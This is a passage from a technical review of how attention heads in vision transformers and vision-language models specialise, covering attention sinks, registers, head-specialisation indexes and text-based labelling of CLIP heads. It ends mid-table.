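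DINOv2 has a larger content-position share than the supervised ViT at every depth. It also spreads its energy over many modes, whereas a few strong modes carry most of the energy in the supervised model. DINOv2's position means form a nearly flat sheet that preserves the layout of the grid through all 12 layers, while those of the supervised ViT shrink towards a line by layer 5. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* suggests that this combination of a stable layout and steadily changing content explains why DINOv2 is better at processing an object's overall shape. This is a conjecture, since the study compared only two models and did not test whether disturbing the layout harms shape recognition. The models also differ in patch size and probably in training data, and DINOv2 has four extra tokens.

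The claim about specialisation matters most for whether heads are simple. Each model has 12 × 12 × 64 = 9,216 modes, most of them dominated by one kind of interaction. The paper also sorts whole heads into content-content, content-position and position-position operators, but a single head can contain modes of different types, as emphasised in the appendix. If one mode of a head favours the left neighbour and another links ears with snouts, no one-sentence rule describes the whole head, even though one describes each mode.

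These energies describe scores before the softmax, and some measure terms that cannot affect attention, because adding the same amount to all of a patch's scores does not change the softmax output. The product c_iᵀ W m, between the attending patch's content and the layer mean, is the same for every patch j and cancels out. The reverse product, mᵀ W c_j, does affect attention, since it makes every patch attend more to a certain kind of content. BFD averages the two into a single figure. Content-content energy has a milder version of the problem, because if all patches of a dim photograph share a component, that component adds the same amount to all of a patch's scores.

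A large share of energy is therefore evidence about the type of information in a head's scores, but it is not the same as a large share of attention. This evidence covers only part of the attention test. The study does not examine what the heads write and removes no heads or modes, so it doesn't show that the model uses any of these interactions to recognise an image.

In newer encoders with rotary position encodings, such as DINOv3, a head's effective query-key matrix depends on the shift between the two patches, so neither decomposition applies without changes.

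### Do patches attend to patches like themselves?

A head that matches by content could make a patch attend to patches that look like it, which would group the parts of an object, or to patches that look different, which would give it information about its surroundings. Pan and colleagues point out that earlier research mostly supported the grouping idea and largely ignored the alternative.

Their measure is the cosine similarity between u and v in each mode, averaged across modes and weighted by the strengths σ. A value of 1 means the two directions coincide, so tokens attend to others that share the feature. A value of 0 means the features are unrelated, and a negative value means they are opposed. In 16 ViTs from six families, including the original ViT, CLIP and DINO, the average was high in early layers and tended to fall with depth. In some models it fell to about zero in the middle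 layers. BFD's two models show the same decline.

Several models, including DINO, the largest ViTs, and SimMIM, depart from the trend and attend more to similar patches again in their last layers. SimMIM is trained to fill in hidden parts of an image. Pan and colleagues suspect that filling in a patch requires consistency with similar patches, while classification benefits from information about different parts of the scene. The best evidence is that SimMIM's late increase disappeared after further training to classify images. The architecture stayed the same, so the training must have caused the change.

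Pan and colleagues also measured attention on 2,001 pictures, each showing a group of similar objects and one that differs. They picked one patch on the odd object and one on a group member, then measured how much of each patch's attention went to its own kind of object, to the other kind, and to the background. In the early layers of most models, patches attended most to their own kind of object. In later layers, the shares going to the other kind and the background grew.

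This result could arise without any change in how heads match content. Early layers contain many local-position heads, and a patch's neighbours usually belong to the same object. A head that spreads its attention evenly would give each region a share equal to its area, which favours the background wherever objects are small. The curves would therefore look much the same if heads only attended over longer distances in deeper layers. The cosine measure does not depend on area, but position can still affect it, because neighbouring patches have similar position embeddings and a head that matches those embeddings will also have similar u and v.

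Dissimilar patches, such as an ear and a snout, can also belong to the same object. This may reconcile Pan's findings with an earlier result from *Demystify Self-Attention in Vision Transformers from a Semantic Perspective* (2022). In a 24-layer ViT, patches containing keypoints, the distinctive details of an image, attended increasingly to other keypoint patches in deeper layers. Keypoint patches need not look alike, so attention between them can rise while attention to similar patches falls.

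*Pay Attention to Your Neighbours* (2024) uses CLIP for semantic segmentation, which means giving every patch a label such as "dog" or "grass". It replaces the usual product of query and key with the product of the two patches' keys, so that patches with similar keys attend strongly to each other. This considerably improves the segmentation. CLIP's keys evidently contain information useful for grouping patches, but its original attention scores do not use that information as well. This makes sense because CLIP is trained to summarize the whole image, without labels for individual patches.

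### From DINO's attention maps to a measure of object preference

The best-known evidence that attention can follow objects came from a much simpler method, looking at the CLS token's attention. In 2021, Caron, Touvron and colleagues reported in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that DINO's CLS token attends to the main object in an image, and that its attention maps roughly outline that object. The original ViT's CLS token also attended to objects, but according to Pan and colleagues, DINO's maps separated them more clearly. Researchers later built segmentation methods by combining the attention maps of patches.

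These maps are strong evidence that a ViT can find objects without being trained on their locations. But they show only the CLS token's attention, not whether patches also attend more to objects when they exchange information with one another.

In *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention each patch receives in each head by adding up the weights from every patch that can attend to it. The heatmaps showed high received attention on foreground objects in some heads and on the background in others. They named this pattern semantic head specialisation and devised an index to measure it.

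The index uses the AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen foreground patch receives more attention than a randomly chosen background patch, with ties counting as half. A head that always favours the foreground scores 1, one that always favours the background scores 0, and one that does not separate them scores 0.5. Since either preference counts as specialisation, the index folds the scale at its midpoint:

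max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

An AUROC below 0.5 is subtracted from 1, so 0.3 becomes 0.7, while 0.8 stays at 0.8. The Semantic Head Specialization index (SHS-Index) averages these values over all images, layers and heads. Object outlines from COCO, a collection of annotated everyday photographs, determine which patches are foreground. Patches on an object's boundary do not count.

He and colleagues tested what image encoders lose when designers restrict attention to save computation. They trained two 32-layer encoders from scratch with the same small language model and data. One used full attention in every layer. In the other, 28 layers divided the image into windows of 64 patches, and a patch could attend only within its own window. The index was 0.606 for the encoder with full attention and 0.577 for the one with windows.

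### What an average near 0.6 means

A score of 0.606 is weak. If we knew whether a head favours object or background, then in a pair with one patch of each, picking the patch that receives more attention would identify the favoured type about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The average could come from a few strongly specialised heads among many that barely distinguish the two regions, and the heatmaps show some clear specialists. It could also come from a slight bias across all heads.

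The baseline is also higher than 0.5 in practice. Folding happens separately for each image, so random deviations in either direction raise the average instead of cancelling out. Suppose a head has no preference, and an image has 100 foreground and 100 background patches whose received attention varies independently. The folded average would then be about 0.53 by chance. But attention maps tend to be smooth, so neighbouring patches do not vary independently. If the 200 patches behaved like 20 independent ones, ten foreground and ten background, the folded average would be 0.61 without any specialisation.

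Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Before folding, the average AUROC in layers 9 to 21 was 0.574 for full attention and 0.534 for chunked windows, whereas heads without a preference should average 0.5. He and colleagues also found that a head tends to keep the same preference across images, and that full attention scored higher than chunked windows on three other image collections, including one of charts and documents. But a head that always attends to the centre of the frame would also favour the foreground, since photographers usually put objects there. A good control would score each attention map against the object outline from a different photograph. This would preserve smoothness and central bias but remove any response to the object itself.

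Part of the gap between the two designs arises because chunked windows limit where attention can go. Each patch's weights add up to one, and all of that weight stays inside the patch's own window. A window of 64 patches thus receives a total weight of 64, or one per patch on average, whether it shows a face or empty sky. A head in those layers cannot favour windows full of object over windows full of background, so it can separate the two only within windows that contain both. The lower index therefore need not mean that the heads learned less distinct roles.

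This matters for the comparison of 16 openly available encoders and VLMs. The 11 with full attention score between 0.610 and 0.648, and the five with chunked windows score between 0.584 and 0.586. The full-attention group is fairly varied and includes DINOv2 and DINOv3, which never trained with a language model, but the chunked models are all similar. Four have the same Qwen2.5-VL encoder design and differ in the size of the attached language model, and the fifth, MiMo-VL, has an encoder of the same dimensions. Their close scores show that language model size hardly affects the index, but they provide little independent evidence about chunked windows in general.

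### Why the index doesn't show that models need these heads

He and colleagues also compared the index with performance on 22 benchmarks, using eight encoders that differed only in their attention design. The designs included full attention, chunked windows, and sliding windows, which overlap and so let information pass between regions. Across the eight encoders, the index correlated with the average benchmark score at r = 0.858.

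This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eight data points (95% interval 0.51 to 0.98), and the researchers trained each design only once. It comes from a checkpoint after 8,000 training steps. After 10,000 steps, the correlation was 0.66 and no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.077), although the later benchmark scores lacked a correction made to the earlier ones.

Even a precise correlation would not establish the cause, because changing the attention design changes several things at once. Wider windows let a patch gather information from farther away, which could improve benchmark scores directly and raise the index as a side effect. He and colleagues also computed rank correlations for a slightly different set of eight designs, adding a hybrid they developed later and omitting the design with the highest index. In that set, mean attention distance predicts the benchmark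 ranking almost as well (0.833) as the index does (0.857). The omitted design did not perform best, despite its high index. Adding a learned outlet to full attention, which lets a head discard some of its weight, raised the index from 0.606 to 0.611 but lowered the average on 20 image benchmarks from 40.92 to 39.95.

The researchers' own intervention also suggests that the model does not particularly rely on heads that separate objects from background, because removing them did not do clearly more damage than removing other heads. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the eight highest-index heads in the full-attention model with their averages, benchmark scores fell by 1.25 points. Doing the same to the eight lowest-index heads lowered scores by 1.07 points. Removing the low-index heads did slightly more damage in a chunked model, and removing the high-index heads did slightly more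 in a sliding-window model.

He and colleagues conclude that specialisation works collectively, because removing all 16 heads together cut the score on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, by 13.8 points but hardly affected the score on MMMU, which depends more on reasoning. A simpler explanation is that each layer of these encoders has 16 heads, so removing all of them presumably leaves the affected layers without any attention. That would harm a model that needs visual detail whether or not its heads had specialised. Testing the collective account would require reducing the heads' preference for objects or background while leaving the rest of their attention intact.

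### Heads that attend within an object, then between objects

A model can separate foreground from background without telling one object from another. To decide whether two objects are the same, it must tell them apart and compare their content. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, gave ViTs this task using pictures of two small coloured shapes on a white background. There were 16 shapes and 16 colours, and two objects counted as the same only if both shape and colour matched. In the main experiments each object filled a block of two by two patches, so the researchers knew exactly which tokens belonged to it.

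A harder version showed four objects in two pairs. The model had to judge whether each pair matched and then whether the two judgements agreed, so a picture with two mismatched pairs counted as "same".

To classify a head, Lepori and colleagues measured how much attention went from an object's patches to patches outside that object, excluding the CLS token, and averaged the result over 1,000 images. They call heads with scores near 0 local and heads with scores near 1 global. In a CLIP encoder further trained on the basic task, local heads dominated the first half of the network. Attention within objects peaked at layer 3, and attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6. On the harder task, attention between the members of a pair peaked at layer 5 and attention from one pair to the other peaked later, which is the order in which a person would solve the problem by hand.

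Individual heads looked simple on one example image. Head 5 in layer 1 attended from left to right within each object, and other heads in that layer did so in other directions. In head 9 of layer 5, all four patches of an object attended to one another, and in head 11 of layer 6, the patches of each object attended to the other object. Head 5 in layer 1 may just be an offset head of the kind that Walmer and colleagues described. If every patch attends to its neighbour on one side, half the patches in a two-by-two object attend to another patch of the same object. The other half would attend outside the object, but the published maps show only the object patches, so this attention would not be visible. More generally, when objects are this small, attending within an object is nearly the same as attending to nearby patches.

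Attention between objects is harder to attribute to nearness, because the objects appeared in random places. But the measure averages over images where the objects match and images where they don't, so it shows that patches attend to the other object, not whether they attend to it more when it matches. A head could locate the other object and copy its properties, and a later component could then compare the two objects.

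The pattern also does not correspond closely to success. The table gives the accuracy of the ViTs that Lepori and colleagues trained on all combinations of shape and colour. Chance accuracy is 50%. The realistic test used rendered pictures of objects on a table, which the models had not trained on.

| Earlier training | Images seen earlier (millions) | Within-then-between pattern | Basic task | Two-pair task | Realistic test |
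|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | yes | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 | yes | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | loosely | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 | no | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 | no | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | – | no | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

MAE lacks the two-stage pattern but does better on both tasks than the model trained on ImageNet labels, which loosely has it. So a model can learn these tasks without a clear division into two stages. DINOv2 keeps the pattern on the realistic pictures but performs at chance, so the pattern does not guarantee a correct comparison. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining produces the pattern. The table is consistent with that, but the models also differ in what they were trained to do.

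Their interventions give firmer evidence about which information the model uses. They found separate sets of directions for colour and shape in the residual stream of CLIP's early layers. Replacing one object's colour component with another's could turn the model's answer from "different" to "same", and replacing the shape component had the same effect. From layer 5 on, these replacements worked no better than chance. In the two-pair task, they also found one direction for "same" and one for "different". Adding the "different" vector to a matching pair at layer 5 reliably made the model treat the pair as mismatched, but adding it in deeper layers failed. This fits the attention maps, in which attention within pairs also peaks at layer 5.

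These experiments changed the token vectors, which sum the output of many components, so they don't identify the heads responsible. In another experiment, Lepori and colleagues manipulated attention directly. They trained ViTs from scratch with an extra loss term that rewarded some heads in middle layers for attending within objects and some heads in later layers for attending between them. When the networks learned the basic task from only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour, the extra term raised test accuracy from 76.5% to 93.9%, and accuracy on combinations absent from training from 76.0% to 92.3%.

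On the two-pair task, the attention term alone left test accuracy at 50.1%. A term that encouraged the network to store colour and shape separately reached only 54.4% alone, but the two terms together reached 94.1%. Heads that compare objects apparently help only if the tokens they read already hold the relevant properties in a usable form. Because the researchers chose the attention pattern, the result shows that such heads can help a network learn the task, but not that CLIP uses them to solve it. Testing that would require removing or patching heads such as head 11 in layer 6 and checking whether CLIP still detects when two objects differ.

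## Heads that put their attention on uninformative patches

A head must distribute all of its attention even when the image contains nothing relevant to it. For example, an offset head has no patch to attend to when its offset points past the edge of the grid, and a head that links ears with snouts finds neither in a photograph of a beach. In such cases, many trained heads attend to one or a few tokens, called attention sinks, that receive attention from almost all positions.

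### Why softmax favours a resting place

If nothing in the image matches what a head responds to and all 197 tokens score 0, each token gets about 0.5% of the attention, and the head adds the average of all the values to the residual stream. That average isn't useful, but it changes the vectors that later components take as input.

If one token instead scores 8 from every position, it gets e⁸ / (e⁸ + 196) = 94% of the attention. If its value vector has length 0.1 and all the others have length 5, the head's output is at most 0.94 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 5 ≈ 0.4 long, so the head is nearly inactive. It can still respond to a good match, because a patch that scores 11 gets 95% of the attention and makes the output about 4.7 long. The sink therefore sets a threshold that a patch's score must exceed before the head writes much.

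In principle, a head could also write nothing by attending to several values that cancel out. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that this stops working once attention concentrates on one token. If the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, no value is longer than V and the output is no longer than δ, then the sink's value is at most

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

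long, which is about 0.76 in the example. They also trained a single head to copy some random tokens and write nothing for others. In every run they tested, training produced a sink with a value near zero.

A sink's value vector can also have ordinary length, in which case every token that attends to the sink receives the same vector. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast. They call the inactive case an adaptive NOP, after the processor instruction that does nothing, but "null sink" is a plainer name. Both produce the same bright column in an attention matrix, so the output test is needed to tell them apart.

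In language models the sink is usually the first token, the only one that the causal mask leaves visible to every other token. A ViT has no causal mask, so no patch is singled out in this way. Even in text, the sink can be somewhere other than the start. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found sinks that move around, often to punctuation, in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

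### High-norm patches and registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigates why an object discovery method worked well with DINO but poorly with DINOv2. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had an output norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% had one above 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to occur on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

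Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what the outliers contained. The classifiers identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers were far better for predicting properties of the whole image. On a dataset of car models, accuracy was 85.2% from a single outlier and 10.8% from a single ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large ViTs learn to recognise redundant patches, discard their content, and use their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

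Their remedy was to give the model extra tokens for this purpose, called registers. Registers have learned starting values, and the model processes them along with the patches and discards them at the end. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared. DINOv2's score on a segmentation benchmark rose from 46.6 to 47.9, and its object discovery score on one image collection rose from 35.3 to 55.4. But the object discovery score of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, fell slightly from 38.8 to 37.1.

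Two years later, in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) achieved much the same effect without retraining. They traced the outliers in OpenCLIP to the feed-forward step of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on outlier patches. They could move the outliers to any patches they chose by copying each neuron's highest activation there and setting its activation to zero elsewhere. The CLS token's attention moved with the outliers. In DINOv2, moving the outliers to an added empty token raised the object discovery score from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a model trained with registers.

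Moving an outlier onto a patch also removes much of the information about what the patch shows. When Jiang and colleagues moved outliers onto misleading words in photographs, the words changed CLIP's classification in 7.5% of cases instead of 50.5%. Painting over the words worked about as well (7.6%).

An empty token does not automatically become a sink. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes adding registers to a robot controller's already trained SigLIP encoder. Early in further training, the registers had barely changed and the old sinks were still there.

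### Different encoders have different sinks

*Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, an analysis on a researcher's own website, compares several models by adding up the attention each token receives from all tokens, then dividing the largest total by the median. A ratio of 100 means the strongest sink receives 100 times as much attention as a typical token.

| Model | Main sinks | Highest ratio | Change in norm at the sinks |
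|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | four patches in the top left corner | 292 | 48-fold increase |
| SigLIP | four patches in the bottom left corner | 353 | 5.6-fold increase |
| CLIP | CLS token; varying patches in middle layers | 110 | none |
| DiT, a diffusion transformer that generates images | weak and temporary | 3.7 | almost none |

In DINOv2, the sinks develop in three phases. The corner patches start with unusual position embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. Swapping these embeddings with those of central patches reduced attention to the corner from 80.3 to 1.7 and raised attention to the centre from 1.0 to 79.8. Over the next layers, heads repeatedly attend to these four patches, whose vectors become more alike. Finally, the feed-forward step of a single layer increases their norm from 7.8 to 407. Blocking attention to the sinks in the first four layers prevented 98% of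 this increase.

Attention therefore concentrates on these patches before their norms grow, which contradicts the common explanation that a high norm attracts attention. The key's direction matters instead. Swapping key directions between sinks and other tokens moved 99% of the attention, while swapping key lengths moved less than 2%. The model rescales each token before computing its key, so a token 400 times as long as another doesn't necessarily have a longer key.

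According to the analysis, SigLIP has fixed corner sinks because it lacks a CLS token to absorb spare attention. DiT has hardly any sinks because learned gates shrink what each attention and feed-forward step adds, so sinks cannot build up from layer to layer. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from comparing models that differ in many other ways.

Papers on the same models support some parts of this account and conflict with other parts. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* confirms that SigLIP's sinks arise from position embeddings. A few positions in the encoder's grid had embeddings with extreme norms, one of 313 against an average of 22, and attention collected there. The paper does not confirm the four corner patches or the ratio of 353.

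The website's account of DINOv2 is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in ViT-Large and bigger models, on redundant patches, whereas the website reports them in a ViT-Base, in the same corner of every image. Fesser and colleagues found that in larger DINOv2 models the CLS token is the main sink in early layers and patches take over later. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, places outlier patches mainly at image boundaries and in the background, which fits both the redundant patches and the corner patches.

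The website reports no rise in norms for CLIP, but Jiang and colleagues found clear outliers in OpenCLIP. Differences between versions of CLIP or in the definition of an outlier may explain this. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers, so it finds outliers even where all norms are similar.

The evidence on image generators is also mixed. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 move during generation and are strongest in the early steps. This is consistent with the description of DiT's sinks as temporary, but not necessarily with the description of them as weak. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) cites work that found high norms at the sinks of diffusion models, so DiT may not be typical.

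### Whether the model uses what a sink contains

Darcet and colleagues interpreted the outliers as places where the model stores information about the whole image. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) similarly holds that sinks often reflect structured computation rather than artifacts. Alternatively, the outliers may only absorb attention. The classifiers show that the outliers contain information about the whole image, but not that the model uses it.

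When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons that produce the outliers in OpenCLIP to zero, without moving the outliers elsewhere, ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each head one extra key and value, computed as averages over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. The added key and value are the same for every image, so they cannot carry information about the image being classified. For this task, OpenCLIP's heads apparently need somewhere to put their attention that has a suitable fixed value, but they don't need it to store information about the image.

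The website's analysis seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' work on whether CLIP needs its sinks at all. Zeroing up to eight of CLIP's patch sinks left accuracy between 54.0% and 54.7%, compared with 54.2% before. However, the CLS token could still absorb attention in this test, whereas Jiang and colleagues stopped the outliers from forming. A model can probably lose some of its sinks without harm if others remain.

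Fesser and colleagues found both null and broadcast sinks in DINOv2's largest model. In early and middle layers, many sinks were null, with value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. In deeper layers, others were broadcast sinks, which had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to all tokens. Only certain heads used sinks. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, some heads did so for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never did.

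Interventions confirmed the difference. Setting a null sink's value to zero hardly changed the final patch vectors, but giving it an ordinary value or blocking attention to it changed them much more. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero changed them a lot. Replacing it with the sink value from another image changed them much less than inserting an ordinary value did, so most of what these sinks broadcast is the same for every image. This weakens the memory interpretation, although small differences between images could still matter for tasks the researchers did not test.

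Registers do not remove the need for sinks. In a DINOv2 model trained with registers, Fesser and colleagues found that most sinks had moved to the registers, where they were again partly null and partly broadcast. A gate that lets a head reduce its own output does remove the need for a null destination, much like the learned outlet that He and colleagues added to their encoder. In a newly trained ViT-Large, gating reduced null sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 60.2% to 61.0%, so more sinks do not necessarily make a model worse.

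### Sinks among a VLM's image tokens

Language backbones have their own attention sink, usually the first text token, and some image tokens can behave like it. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that certain patches in LLaVA received strong attention regardless of which word was attending. For example, "knife" and "cup" both attended to the same irrelevant patches. The hidden states of these patches had extreme values in the same two dimensions as the hidden state of the backbone's first token.

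Kang and colleagues identify sinks by dividing a token's largest absolute value in these dimensions by the root mean square of the whole vector. They count the token as a sink if the result is at least 20. The extreme values appear in layer 2 and persist until the last layer. In one image collection, about 90.5% of sink tokens lay in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens, so sinks were only modestly more concentrated there.

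Blocking attention from the text to these sink tokens had little effect on LLaVA's answers about which objects were present, while blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced performance considerably. The comparison is imperfect because the random tokens changed from layer to layer. But sink tokens also contributed much less to the heads' outputs than other image tokens did, which supports the same conclusion.

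If this attention is wasted, redirecting it to the rest of the image might help. Kang and colleagues selected heads that attended substantially to the image and mostly to tokens other than sinks. In these heads, they took 60% of the attention on all sinks and divided it among the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. LLaVA's accuracy on the object questions rose from 84.8% to 85.9%, and its score on a broader test, MM-Vet, rose from 31.1 to 33.7. With the newer Qwen2-VL, the MM-Vet score rose only from 63.2 to 63.5. When they did the same in every head, LLaVA could no longer produce answers and scored 0.0 on all three tests, so many heads evidently need the attention they put on sinks.

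The method also takes attention from text sinks, which increases the total attention to the image, so these gains don't show that the attention on image sinks was the problem. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined image sinks on their own in ten VLMs. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times its equal share of the attention on the image and lay outside the object in question. These tokens received 24% to 81% of the image attention in seven models and at most 12% in the other three.

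After subtracting the average image key, Zhang and colleagues found that the sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. Key direction separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models, whereas the hidden-state norm failed in some. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the image attention. A random key of the same length attracted at most 9%. Key direction also matters in the website's account of DINOv2.

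In four of the models, Zhang and colleagues removed this direction from the sinks' keys. The attention went back to the text sink, not to the queried object, and accuracy changed by at most three points. Forcing the freed attention onto the image increased attention to the object by up to 2.6 times but did not improve accuracy. Kang and colleagues did report gains from redirecting attention, but their models, tests and choice of heads were different. So far, there is little reason to expect redirecting attention to help newer VLMs much.

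The sinks can originate in either half of a VLM. InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 share a vision encoder but have different backbones, and their image sinks hold 2% and 24% of the image attention, respectively, which suggests that the backbone causes the difference. In a version of LLaVA, however, Jiang and colleagues found that outliers from the vision encoder also attracted attention in the backbone. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that sinks passed on in this way play a crucial role. But when Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers to a register and did not pass it to the backbone, the average over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, so at least that model did not need whatever the outliers had stored.

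### How sinks distort attention maps

In the four models that Zhang and colleagues edited, image sinks received 29% to 77% of the image attention in the layer where they were strongest, but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. A map of attention weights alone therefore greatly exaggerates their importance. If the map also weighted each token by the length of its value vector, most null sinks would look nearly blank.

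Before the edit, the most-attended image token was never on the queried object. Afterwards, the most-attended token was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model, although the object had gained no attention. This matters for methods that use attention to choose which part of an image to enlarge. When such a method enlarged a region with Qwen3-VL-8B, the region missed the object 78% of the time using the original attention map and 10% using the edited one.

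Removing sinks from an attention map can also hide something the model uses. In Gemma 4, most layers attend only within a sliding window, and the text sink is often outside the question's window. Some image tokens act as sinks instead, but their values are of ordinary size and they dominate the attention output in those layers. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image so that the whole prompt fit in the window, a third to a half of the question's attention in these layers moved back to the text. Editing the sinks' keys at full image size changed Gemma 4's output much more than it changed the outputs of the other models with sinks.

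## Heads that write one kind of property, such as colour or location

A head's attention pattern can be a poor predictor of what its value-output matrix writes, as attention sinks show. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the shared space of CLIP's image and text vectors to describe the output of individual heads in words.

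### CLIP's image vector as a sum

CLIP computes its image vector by multiplying the CLS token's final state by a learned matrix P, which maps it into the shared space. That final state is a running sum of the token's starting vector z₀, the output a_l of each attention step and the output f_l of each feed-forward step. Since P is linear, it can be applied to each term separately:

image vector = P z₀ + Σ P a_l + Σ P f_l

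The attention terms split further by head and by token. If the CLS token gives token i the weight α_i in one head, then token i contributes

c_i = α_i P W_O W_V x_i

through that head. Adding up c_i over all tokens gives the head's direct contribution to the image vector. Adding it up over all heads and layers instead gives the direct contribution of one patch. Before applying P, the model also rescales the CLS token, which is not a linear step. Gandelsman and colleagues record the scale for each image and treat it as a constant.

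CLIP scores a label by taking the dot product of the image vector and the label's text vector, then dividing by their lengths. The image vector is a sum that includes a term from each head, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Each head therefore adds its own number to the score of every candidate label, such as "A photo of a dog".

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter in three OpenCLIP models by replacing some of them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images. Replacing all the feed-forward terms at once lowered ViT-L's accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%, and lowered the other two models' accuracy by 1.7 and 3.2 percentage points. Replacing the terms from every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy fell steeply when they replaced those from the last four as well.

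This experiment changed only the final sum and left the input to every layer unchanged. It shows that late heads write most of the image vector, but it doesn't show that the early layers are unnecessary, because the late heads use token vectors that the early layers and feed-forward steps built.

### Labelling a head with TextSpan

TextSpan, the labelling procedure in the same study, takes one head's contributions for many images and a pool of candidate sentences. It first projects the sentences' text vectors onto the part of the shared space that the head's contributions occupy. Then it repeats three steps:

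1. For each sentence, compute the dot product of its vector with the head's contribution for every image, and take the variance of these numbers.
2. Pick the sentence with the largest variance.
3. Remove that sentence's direction from all the contributions and from the remaining text vectors.

Suppose a head's contributions for four images are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1). The candidates are "red" at (1, 0), "warm colours" at (0.8, 0.6) and "beach" at (0, 1). Their variances are 9, 6.1 and 1, so TextSpan picks "red". After TextSpan removes that direction, "warm colours" shrinks to (0, 0.6) and its variance falls to 0.36, so TextSpan picks "beach" second. The third step stops the list from filling with near-synonyms.

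Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L. For one head in layer 21, the top five sentences gave the photo's location as the Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul. The sentences for another head described arches, triangles, ovals, rectangles and spheres. For at least four heads, the top five sentences all described colours or colour schemes, so no single head is responsible for colour.

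The top sentences for a "counting" head in layer 23 included "Image with six subjects", but also "An image of the number 3" and "The number fifteen", so the head may respond to written numbers as well as to how many objects there are. Other heads have no obvious theme. The top sentences for one head in layer 21 cover dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls.

When the researchers searched for the images in which a head's contribution best matched its top sentence, the results usually fitted the description, which gives some support to the labels. They also traced contributions back to image patches. For one image, a location head's strongest direction was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed to it showed the Eiffel Tower.

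A less convincing check was to replace every late head's contribution with its projection onto 60 TextSpan sentences, and everything else with its average. Accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 72.8%. But a ViT-L head's values have only 64 dimensions, so its contributions occupy about 64 of the shared space's 768 dimensions, and almost any 60 independent directions within that subspace would preserve most of the information. Stronger evidence is that the descriptive sentences preserved accuracy better than random vectors or common English words at every size tested, from 10 directions to 60. Bortolussi, Rodolà and colleagues (2024) similarly relate the specialisation of heads in vision transformers to the low-dimensional structure of their outputs.

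The labels also depend on which candidate sentences are in the pool. ChatGPT wrote the 3,498 sentences, including some that Gandelsman and colleagues requested after early results showed patterns such as colours and letters. A head whose output varies with colour can only get five colour labels if the pool has enough colour sentences. If a head responds to something the pool doesn't describe, it gets the nearest available sentences, which may have little in common. The lack of a clear theme is therefore weak evidence that a head has no role.

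### How many heads have a clean label?

Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that not every head captures a single property, but they don't count the exceptions. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) applied TextSpan to the last four layers of six CLIP models. They had ChatGPT give each head a one-word label based on the sentences TextSpan assigned to it, then checked by hand how many heads had at least three sentences that fitted the label.

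*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025), a follow-up, replaced the manual check with three language models and counted a sentence as fitting only if all three agreed. The table compares the results for the same six models. "Clean" means all five sentences fitted.

| Model and training data | Heads | Three or more fit, 2024 | Three or more fit, 2025 | Clean, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
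| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 48 | 44% | 75% | 17% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 48 | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 48 | 35% | 79% | 21% |
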